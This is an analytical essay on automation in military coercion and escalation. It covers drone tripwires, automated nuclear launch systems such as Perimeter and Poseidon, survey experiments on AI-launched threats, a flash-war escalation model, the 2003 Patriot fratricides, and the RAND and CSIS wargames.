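During the Cold War, the United States kept thousands of troops in Germany as a "tripwire". Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, writes that they "were deployed to die". A Soviet invasion would have killed Americans, making it hard for any president to stay out of the war. The troops were expensive to keep in Germany, but most of their value as a signal came from this constraint on the president.

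Robots would make a poor tripwire. Leys imagines Congress replacing American soldiers on the border between the two Koreas with armed robotic sentries. The sentries might fight just as well, but South Korea would know that an American president could let North Korea destroy them without responding. South Korea might then build up its own forces, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

This is a thought experiment, but Leys offers one real comparison. Americans were outraged in January 2016 when Iran detained ten US Navy personnel, but hardly reacted that December when China seized a Navy underwater drone. The experiments on lost aircraft also suggest that the public reacts less strongly when the aircraft has no crew. None of this evidence shows whether an ally or an enemy would notice the difference and act on it.

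The tripwire argument also applies only to deterrence by punishment. Robot sentries that could stop an invasion at the border would deter by denial, even if no one mourned their loss. Leys accepts that adding robots to a tripwire force without replacing its soldiers might slightly strengthen the American commitment, because the force would fight better.

### Crewed and uncrewed bombers

Lin-Greenberg told Military Times about a wargame that he left out of his paper on shootdowns. Players had to plan a show of force after a rogue state launched an intercontinental ballistic missile. They could send a B-2, the American stealth bomber with a crew of two, or an imaginary uncrewed bomber with similar characteristics. Some chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both. Lin-Greenberg interpreted the crewed bomber as a signal of resolve and the uncrewed one as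 a signal of capability and robustness.

He gave no counts, so the strength of the preference is unknown. The players were also the ones sending the signal, and nobody tested whether its recipients would have found a B-2 more alarming.

Players chose differently when they needed information. In another game, which Lin-Greenberg describes in his dissertation, seven teams had to photograph a suspected training camp just inside Katunia, using a Predator drone or the crewed MC-12. Six teams sent only the Predator, mainly to avoid losing a crew. The seventh sent both aircraft, partly because it thought Katunia would hesitate to fire on people, so the crew served as a small tripwire. The difference from the bomber game makes sense because a show of force is meant to influence those who see it, and a photograph is equally useful whether or not the aircraft has a crew.

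Low stakes are an advantage for milder messages, as Lin-Greenberg argues. A government can press a territorial claim by sending a drone, and its rival can reject the claim by shooting the drone down. But neither government learns much about what the other would do if the dispute became serious.

### Zegart's case for cheap threats

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks theorists have overrated costly signals. She divides cost into blood, treasure and political will, and drones require little of each. In 2014 a Reaper cost about $12 million and an F-22 fighter about ten times as much, while keeping one American service member in Afghanistan cost $2.1 million a year.

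Zegart argues that if a war is likely to be long, staying power matters more than willingness to start it. Sending troops proves that a country is willing to start a fight, but its voters may tire of the casualties, and the opponent can plan to outlast them. A country with drones can truthfully say, in Zegart's words, "I can send drones at you, all day long, with no risk to me."

Zegart and the older theorists both try to explain how a government can raise *p*, the target's estimate of the chance that the threat is real. A costly signal raises *p* by showing how much the government cares, whereas drones raise it because carrying out the threat requires so little sacrifice that the government need not care very much.

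In a later article, *Cheap fights, credible threats*, Zegart adds a survey of 259 foreign military officers who were taking courses at American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. She concludes from it that costly signals are less credible than theorists assumed. According to Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she was thinking of future drones, essentially uncrewed fighter jets, and not of Predators and Reapers. Her claim is also strongest where a state with armed drones confronts one that has none. The officers were giving opinions about coercion rather than responding to real threats.

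Lin-Greenberg's survey of the American public supports one of Zegart's premises, since voters seem readier to back operations that use drones. Lin-Greenberg also asked respondents about an attack on a chemical weapons laboratory. When the attack was likely to succeed, 77% approved of using drones, 61% crewed aircraft and 53% ground troops. When it was likely to fail, approval fell to 40%, 20% and 16%. The chance of success affected approval more than the type of force did. The survey measured approval for starting an operation, whereas Zegart's argument depends on support for continuing one.

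Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto take a much less favourable view. In a passage quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), they agree that drones do serious harm to terrorist groups, but find that constant surveillance and low-risk strikes make it hard to communicate clear threats or promise restraint. A militant leader with a drone overhead all day has little reason to think that good behaviour will make it go away, so *q* stays high. Grieco and Hutto are writing about counterterrorism, while Zegart mainly has states in mind.

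Zegart described conflicts in which only one side has armed drones, and these are now less common because so many countries have them. India and Pakistan both used them in 2025. Russia has kept up drone attacks on Ukrainian cities for years, which supports her point about staying power, but Ukraine has not given in. Ukraine has drones too, so the case is not a fair test, but it is still a reason not to assume that a country will yield because its enemy can keep hurting it cheaply.

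### What Perimeter did

A government can also commit itself to a threat by letting a machine carry it out. The usual example is the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Popular accounts often describe it as a computer that would have started a nuclear war by itself.

The Soviet system left the launch decision to a human, Schwartz and Horowitz explain. Once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

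So a person was in the loop, though a much less senior one than usual. That officer might not have been very free to decide, since someone who had lost contact with Moscow and whose instruments showed nuclear explosions would have had few reasons to hold back.

Perimeter was also a weak signal, because the Soviet government kept it secret, and a threat cannot deter an adversary who does not know about it. The Western public learned of the system only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American first strike killed the Soviet leaders. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, later said it also had a calming effect, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance to retaliate.

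Schwartz and Horowitz think that Perimeter may still be active in some form.

### Poseidon

Poseidon is a very large Russian torpedo with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead, designed to cross an ocean and destroy coastal targets. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) includes underwater drones of this kind among the weapons Russia is developing to get around missile defences. Vladimir Putin unveiled the project in 2018 and announced in October 2025 that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the torpedo's reactor had run. Little about the weapon is public, and outside estimates of the warhead's yield range from about two megatons to a hundred.

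The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called the weapon autonomous. The torpedo has to navigate largely on its own, because it would travel thousands of kilometres and radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. There is no public evidence that it can choose a target or decide to start an attack. As far as outsiders know, people would make both decisions, as they would with a ballistic missile.

It is not publicly known whether Russia could recall a Poseidon torpedo after launching it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a 5,000-kilometre voyage would take about two days, long enough for a government to change its mind. Launching a Poseidon would amount to a two-day ultimatum if Russia could recall it, and an irreversible commitment to attack if it could not. The long voyage makes Poseidon poorly suited to a disarming first strike, but matters much less for retaliation.

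### The Estonia experiment

No government is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there.

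In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that artificial intelligence will launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should help its allies cross it.

The first survey divided 800 members of the public between the two versions. Because a real system might have an override, the second survey, with about 1,060 people, dropped a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In the third, 117 members of parliament read both versions in random order.

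| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of a launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

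In the first survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide. Overall support for crossing it was still between 42% and 47%. Automation did not make the public see Russia as significantly more threatening or increase support for military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz suspect that the explicit nuclear threat alone had already pushed those answers close to their maximum.

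Spelling out the threat seems to have mattered more than automating it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper, also report answers to a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear use. On a seven-point scale of how well the threat worked, the MPs averaged 2.5 after the vague warning, 2.8 after the explicit threat under Putin's control and 3.0 after the automated one. (Everyone read the vague warning first, so part of the initial rise could come from answering the same question again.)

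The MPs' answers do not fit the theory very well. Automation is supposed to make people back down by making the strike more believable, but the MPs became more willing to back down without finding it more believable. The nine-point difference is also only about ten people in a group of 117. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for yielding to a machine, but they did not test either explanation. The first requires MPs to dislike uncertainty itself, because an uncertain estimate of 39% implies the same average danger as a confident one.

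A less obvious problem with the public results is that, in the first survey, automation did not increase the extra risk from defiance. It raised *p*, the expected chance of a nuclear strike if NATO defied the threat, by 12.3 points, and *q*, the expected chance of a strike even if NATO complied, by over 13. On the simple calculation, automation therefore gave Britain no additional reason to comply. Respondents still became more opposed to defying the threat, perhaps because they wanted nothing to do with such a frightening system. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident could help the side making the threat. That would be reasonable if backing down got the system switched off sooner, but complying adds little safety if the system stays on.

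### Would an automated threat work in a real crisis?

The scenario told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was on. A real government would find this very hard to establish. In a game of chicken, the other driver can see a steering wheel thrown out of the window, but an override could be a few lines of code or a telephone line to a bunker. A test could prove that a computer was able to launch a missile, but not that nobody was able to stop it. Putin could therefore announce that he had given up control, keep a hidden off switch, and have the benefit of the threat without most of the danger. NATO would know this and would discount the announcement.

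Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that leaders may be reluctant to give up control, but argue that a claim to have done so can have an effect as long as it has some chance of being true. They may be right, but the effect would be smaller. If people gave the claim a one-in-four chance of being true, and otherwise treated the threat as one that Putin controlled, the 12.3-point rise would shrink to about three points.

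A government could try to remove the doubt by making the system impossible to stop, but then it could not correct a mistake. Leys illustrates this problem with another version of the Korean case, in which the United States programmes robots to attack North Korea if enough of its troops cross the border. To convince South Korea that it would not call the robots off, Washington would have to make them cut all contact with their commanders as soon as their software triggered a strike. A software fault or a large military exercise might then start a war.

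The system in the Estonia scenario would be much more prone to error than Perimeter. Perimeter required both signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and the loss of contact with the country's leaders, and few events other than a nuclear attack could produce both. The imaginary Russian system would fire after detecting a conventional missile or a strike aircraft, which are easier to misidentify. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, once mistook an airliner for a fighter.

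The other side could also automate its response, and an automated threat works only if the opponent can still back down. If NATO had automated its own response before Russia's announcement, or at the same moment, neither side could back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that target states could instead announce beforehand that they will not yield to nuclear threats. This would make the threat less useful without requiring a machine, though it too would make it harder to back down. The temptation to match an opponent has some support from a RAND wargame, in which players switched weapons to more autonomous settings to show resolve.

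Past experience gives governments little reason to expect this kind of blackmail to work. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into the Kargil area of Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would persuade India to accept the result. India fought to drive them out. Pakistan had no automated system, so the case doesn't show whether one would have helped. But India was defending territory it held and had strong reasons to resist, as NATO would in Estonia.

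### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States may need its own system for defence, and proposed considering "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the case, hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president less time to respond to an attack. A first strike might destroy the command network before anyone could order retaliation, and an enemy who believed this might be tempted to attack.

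This proposal avoids the main weakness of the Estonian threat. Most people already believe that a country would retaliate after a nuclear attack on its own territory, so the machine would only have to ensure that the country could. In Schelling's game, such a system would lower the value of a surprise attack.

It would also raise the chance of firing by mistake, which is the most common objection. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated the report as a malfunction, partly because, according to War on the Rocks, the number of missiles was suspiciously low and radar had not detected them. An AI system might not draw that inference, and there is very little data on nuclear war to train one on. Schwartz and Horowitz add that machine-learning systems are harder to understand than a rule-based system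 like Perimeter, and that an enemy might hack them. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who favour using AI for other nuclear tasks, want a human in the loop for choosing targets and using the weapons.

The United States also has less need of a dead hand than the proposal suggests. Its missile submarines could survive an attack on Washington, although they might not receive an order to fire. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan dealt with this by delegating launch authority to other people in certain circumstances. An officer with that authority might launch without good reason, but could at least question an implausible warning. An automatic launch system would also be hard to reconcile with the country's public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons.

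The argument for automatic retaliation is stronger for a country with a small arsenal and a few leaders whom an enemy might kill at the start of a war. A 2022 North Korean law requires the country's forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. Outsiders do not know whether a computer or an officer would carry out that order, and North Korea has little reason to disclose this.

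## Automated exchanges faster than human decisions

The imaginary launch system in the Estonia experiment would fire when NATO crossed a line. Two opposing automated systems could go further, reacting to each other before anyone on either side understood why the first shot was fired. Writers on military AI sometimes call this a "flash war". It would require each reply to be larger than the last and people to be too slow to intervene. If the replies shrink, the exchange will end by itself, even if it is fast. Growing replies can still be dangerous when they are slow, as in the exchange between Israel and Iran in February 2018.

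### One exchange, step by step

The American Patriot air-defence system has been used in automatic mode in two wars. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with it for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that in semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if an operator approves, which puts a human "in the loop". In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human "on the loop".

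The first four steps below follow Hawley's description. The last adds an opponent with a similar system.

| Step | What the machine does | What a supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The radar picks up an object and follows it | Add outside information, such as a list of friendly flights |
| Classification | Software compares the object's flight path and other features with stored criteria | Question the label |
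| Engagement | The system fires at once, or waits for approval, depending on the mode | Halt or refuse the shot |
| Flight | The missile steers towards its target | Abort the missile |
| The opponent's reply | Enemy sensors detect the launch or the damage, and enemy software goes through the same steps | Nothing, except stop the next shot from their own side |

The time available to decide whether to fire depends on the target. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes a case in which a Patriot crew had about one minute.

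People can be rushed into decisions even when no weapon is heading towards them. According to The Forge, Israeli reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target produced by Lavender, an AI program that Israel used in Gaza in 2023 and 2024. That is hardly enough time to investigate a recommendation before approving it.

An automated exchange continues only if one side's action triggers a response from the other side's machines. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and policy organisation, identifies three kinds of system that already have to work at machine speed: programs that counter cyber or electronic attacks, devices that protect vehicles from anti-tank rockets, and missile defences. An interceptor destroys only a rocket that the enemy has already fired, so it is unlikely to trigger a response from the enemy's software. A system that fires back at the launcher can trigger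 one. The most widely used automated weapons are interceptors, which makes them among the least likely to start a spiral of escalation unless they fire at the wrong target.

### When the replies grow

A simple model separates the size of the replies from their speed. Suppose side A answers every attack with one *a* times as large, and side B answers with one *b* times as large. If B's first attack has size 1, A's reply has size *a* and B's next attack has size *ab*. After *n* round trips, B's attack has size

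(*ab*)ⁿ

The violence grows if *ab* is greater than 1 and dies away if it is less than 1. With *a* = 1.3 and *b* = 0.9, *ab* is 1.17, and after 15 round trips the attacks are about ten times as large as at the start. Side B hits back a little less hard than it was hit, so it may think it is the one showing restraint. But for the violence to shrink, B's multiplier would have to be below 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

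| *a* | *b* | *ab* | Size of attack after 15 round trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.17 | 10.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 17.4 |
| 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

The second row could describe two sides that intend to match each other's attacks. If each side overestimates its own damage by 10%, it will retaliate 10% too hard, and the attacks will grow more than seventeenfold. India said in May 2025 that it was answering Pakistan with the "same intensity", but Pakistan disagreed.

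The formula does not include speed. The tenfold growth in the first row takes 30 seconds if a round trip takes two seconds, and two and a half hours if a round trip takes ten minutes. The rules for replying determine whether attacks grow or shrink, but a faster exchange leaves people less time to change those rules. A supervisor who needed one minute to understand the situation and intervene would act after 30 of the fast round trips, when the attacks were over 100 times their original size. In the slow exchange, the same supervisor could intervene before the other side had replied once.

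These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. Both sides would probably run out of weapons well before a hundredfold increase. Distance also limits the speed of an exchange. A missile travelling at one kilometre a second needs 100 seconds to cover 100 kilometres, so two sides that far apart could not complete a round trip in less than 200 seconds, however fast their computers were. Two-second round trips are plausible in cyberspace, in electronic warfare, and between machines that are already close together, but not in most missile exchanges.

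The multipliers would also change during the exchange. A first death might raise them suddenly, while a good defence could lower them. If A bases its reply on the damage it suffers, and its defences stop half of each attack, its effective multiplier falls from 1.3 to 0.65. The product of the two multipliers is then 0.585, and the exchange dies down. Those defences might have to work at machine speed, so automation could also limit the violence. They would not lower A's multiplier if its software replied to launches instead of damage.

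### The 2010 flash crash

The usual real-world example of a runaway exchange between machines is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices suddenly collapsed and then largely recovered, mostly within an hour. Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, puts the temporary loss at one trillion dollars within minutes, and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the view that trading algorithms enabled and amplified it. The algorithms were not programmed to crash the market. They followed rules that made sense individually, but falling prices led to sales that pushed prices down further.

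The crash supports the idea that fast automated systems can produce a large effect that none of their owners wanted. It is weaker evidence about war, partly because of how the crash ended. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. US markets have since added more safeguards, including a 15-minute halt in all share trading if the main index falls 7% in a day.

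Johnson points out that no authority above states could impose fail-safes of this kind on them. An exchange can halt every trader at once because they all trade through it. If one army's software paused for five seconds, the enemy's would carry on, and the army that paused might lose whatever was hit in the meantime. Strikes also could not be cancelled afterwards, as the trades were.

Markets have another source of stability that wars lack. When a share loses half its value for no good reason, it becomes a bargain and eventually attracts buyers, who help steady the price. In a war, the destruction of half a radar network draws in no one with a similar interest in restoring stability, and it may encourage an enemy to attack.

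Trading algorithms, however, deal with each other all day, and many belong to firms that can sell as much as they like, while military systems are usually not firing and have limited ammunition. The crash shows that the feedback is possible among machines built to interact constantly, but it provides little evidence of how often weapons would get into the same situation.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

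Patriot's record in the invasion of Iraq provides better evidence about whether people can supervise fast weapons. Early on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado aircraft were returning to Kuwait while a US Patriot battery watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When the second Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not respond to an automatic radio query asking whether it was friendly. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen aboard.

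The British inquiry found many causes, most of them fairly mundane. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, so a descending aircraft could fit them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without giving the crew a warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification system used by every coalition aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. (The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a cause, but it means that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that the machine was acting without people.)

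Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. A human approved the shot but had little information beyond what the computer supplied.

After this incident, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that there would be a second look before anything was fired, though the computers could stay in automatic mode. In early April, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired immediately. According to Hawley, the missile's seeker looked for the ballistic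 missile and found a US Navy F-18 instead, and the pilot was killed.

The standby rule was meant to give people an extra decision, but it turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. The officer who gave the order either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

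The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined the whole campaign and called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, probably destroying every one, and none caused damage or deaths. The main argument for fast automated defence is that interceptions like these prevent losses that might lead to heavier attacks.

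But the nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 coalition flights. The two friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down were about one in 20,000 of those flights, but two of the 11 targets it engaged. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a system that is almost always right can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

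In a third incident, a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Fox News reported that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft, which hit the battery's radar in response. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a less reliable source, the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the equipment on automatic, which may have saved their lives. Of the three incidents, this one is closest to an automated exchange because a machine's action provoked an attack, although one side still had a human pilot.

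Hawley doubts that better training would solve the problem completely. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over at short notice. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns, Hawley warned the Army about using the automatic mode. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been few friendly aircraft to hit.

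The incidents are good evidence that supervision can fail even when the supervisors are present and officially in charge. They do not show a spiral, since both aircraft that Patriot shot down belonged to its own side and nobody retaliated. People also changed the rules within days. After the F-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Waiting for permission would often have been too slow against ballistic missiles, but Iraq fired no more that Patriot needed to stop.

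### RAND's wargame

Analysts have had to rely on wargames for evidence about conflicts in which both sides have automated forces. The best known appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND. It is set in a future where China is the dominant power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four countries have AI and large numbers of autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if decisions were made that fast.

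In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the moves, China first announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision aid, but the attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China watched the exercise but took no action.

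China next imposed a limited blockade of Japan, in which its AI assigned one destroyer to one port. The American players could not understand the purpose of this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.

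The allies then decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which caused damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew beyond missile range, and China declared victory. The American players said that they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

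In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls wondering beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. The first deaths "really raised the temperature", and the game changed afterwards. This fits the experiments on lost aircraft quite well, since losing people provoked a strong response while losing machines provoked little until the losses accumulated.

Players also used the autonomy settings to show resolve by giving up control. In the only example the Foundation describes, which involved autonomous missile defences, China neither responded to the signal nor backed down, and it went on to blockade Japan.

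RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people had not expected and could not manage. But the published sequence of moves suggests that misunderstanding and the loss of machines mattered at least as much as speed. The one-ship blockade was confusing, but it was not fast. China may have thought that sinking an empty cargo ship was fairly safe, but the allies did not. This is a good example of inadvertent escalation, though it could have happened at any speed. People chose to sink the submarine after the allies had decided that they would tolerate no more.

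RAND's researchers considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to attack, as on the American and Japanese side. They considered it most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed, as on the Chinese side, where AI directed operations and a crewed submarine was at risk. The safer arrangement had a military disadvantage, because it left the allies reacting to China, which controlled when the conflict escalated.

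A single game cannot establish any of this. The outcome depended on the particular players, and there was no comparison game in which the same countries fought with slower machines. RAND calls the report exploratory. Its game has the weaknesses War on the Rocks finds in most wargames: few runs and many uncontrolled variables, often because of cost.

### The CSIS crisis games

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) tried a more controlled approach in early 2023. Its researchers said that nobody had properly tested the claims about AI and escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. All played Green State, which has promised to defend its small ally, Orange State, against Purple State. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a first strike.

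The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups, which received the same information except for an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew how Purple's AI compared with Green's. The other knew only that Purple had AI, not how good it was or how Purple was using it. The researchers had fixed Purple's moves beforehand to become more aggressive in each of three rounds, but the players did not know this.

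In the first round, a crisis without fighting, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The options were diplomatic, informational, military or economic, and ranged in intensity from 1 to 6. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in the types of response they chose or in average intensity. Players in both groups looked for ways to talk to Purple's leaders and calm the crisis.

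The groups did differ in how they spread their choices. Those who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of response ten times, compared with four times in the other group, partly because they expected Purple's systems to notice weak signals. Those who did not know chose responses of intensity 3 for 60% of their choices, compared with 36% in the other group, to test what Purple could do.

Purple began its attacks in the second round, striking an airfield and a naval base in Orange State and killing up to 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers. In the third, it launched conventional strikes across the region, hitting Green's early-warning radars, satellites and airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The two groups' ratings of the risk of nuclear escalation did not differ significantly in either round, nor did the groups differ significantly in which parts of Purple's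 military network they wanted to attack.

In the third round, players who knew about Purple's AI favoured limited conventional strikes that left Purple a way out. Players who did not know hit harder, though without using nuclear weapons, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate".

CSIS concluded from the first round that AI had "no observable effect on strategy". This is a reason to doubt that AI makes every crisis more dangerous, but it has little bearing on the argument about speed, because the experiment varied what players knew about Purple's AI, not how fast anyone's weapons acted. Players had time to discuss each move, and Purple followed a script, so the two sides' automated replies could not set each other off.

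The groups were also small, with about 15 people in each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The one significant result could also be due to chance. CSIS made about six main comparisons, and if each had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would be significant by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they need more players, more non-Americans, and more versions of the scenario, including one with no AI.

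Players who knew about Purple's AI considered attacking the systems that helped Purple make decisions, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Players in the other group worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working with old information and giving worse advice. An attack meant to slow an enemy's automated systems could also cut off the people who might have restrained them.

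### Tactical speed and political speed

Missiles and software may act in seconds, but governments can still take hours or days to decide whether to widen a war. Johnson's article on inadvertent escalation draws on a school of thought in which technology causes wars through its political effects, not through changes on the battlefield. In this view, a new weapon affects escalation only to the extent that it changes what each side expects the other to do and how well it expects the other to fight.

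Recent clashes between states give this view some support. Drones featured in the fighting between Israel and Iran in 2018 and between India and Pakistan in 2025, but leaders and commanders still decided when and how to reply. Both crises escalated anyway, as the simple model would predict if the replies were getting larger. But the pace of human decisions left time for Russia to intervene in the first crisis and the United States in the second. The Forge makes a similar point about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Kargil conflict of 1999, when slow decisions gave leaders a chance to reconsider.

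CSIS adds that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. Its researchers also argue that an algorithm trained on past crises would tend to predict peace, because wars are rare and extra reconnaissance flights are common. This may be true of software that estimates probabilities from history, but the Patriot missile system's computer applied fixed criteria. It classified a friendly Tornado jet as a missile, even though friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one. Designers of defences often prefer broad criteria because missing a real attack could be fatal.

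The sceptics are probably right that a few seconds of automated shooting would not by itself commit a government to a long war. But the shooting could sink a ship or kill many people without anyone having decided to do so. Leaders would then have time to deliberate, but they would be responding to a much worse situation than the one before the shooting.

Speed could also have political effects before any weapon fires. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the wargame report, argues in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a state facing very fast weapons may fear losing most of its forces in a sudden attack and feel pressure to strike first. In Schelling's game, this corresponds to a higher value for a surprise attack. The fear would be the kind of political effect Johnson has in mind, but Johnson also allows that uncertainty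 about what an enemy's AI might do could make a government more cautious.

Laird also worries about how machines would respond to restraint. A commander who reduces attacks may be hoping for a pause and a chance to negotiate, but an enemy system programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the reduction as an opening and attack harder. In the model, one side's multiplier would fall while the other's rose, so the violence might not decrease. RAND's wargame report also predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation. This is still only a prediction, and designers could write the software differently, for instance by making it reduce its own attacks when the enemy does.

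One side can also limit escalation on its own. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. In the model, this could work because the violence depends on the product of the two multipliers. If A lowered its own from 1.3 to 1, the product would fall from 1.17 to 0.9, and the attacks would shrink even if B changed nothing. But B might notice that A no longer hit back as hard, and raise its own multiplier to take advantage. In RAND's game, the more cautious side was also the one that withdrew.

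## Early warning and the risk of false alarms

A Patriot crew may have about a minute to decide whether to fire. A government that detects a nuclear missile coming from another continent has up to half an hour, but its mistakes could be far worse. Early warning gives leaders time to move bombers, take shelter or call the other side. It also lets them fire their own missiles before the enemy's arrive. This option, known as launch on warning, means a false alarm could start a nuclear war. In Schelling's game, *P* is the chance that a side attacks by mistake. AI would lower *P* if it caught such errors and raise it if it introduced new ones.

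### From launch to decision

A missile fired from a silo takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15 minutes. The table shows when each step in the American warning system would happen during a long-range attack. The times are approximate because the exact ones are secret and depend on the attack.

| Minutes after launch | Stage | What happens |
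|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection | Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines |
| 2–4 | Fusion and assessment | Computers combine the data and estimate how many missiles there are and where they are going. Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, check the sensors and report how confident they are |
| 5–8 | Conference | Senior officers brief the president by telephone |
| 8–14 | Decision | The president chooses a response or decides to wait |
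| About 10 | Confirmation | Ground radars in the far north pick up the warheads |
| 25–30 | Impact | The first warheads arrive |

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". Waiting for radar data uses up part of that time, and a submarine attack might leave almost none. Missiles between India and Pakistan could arrive in less than ten minutes.

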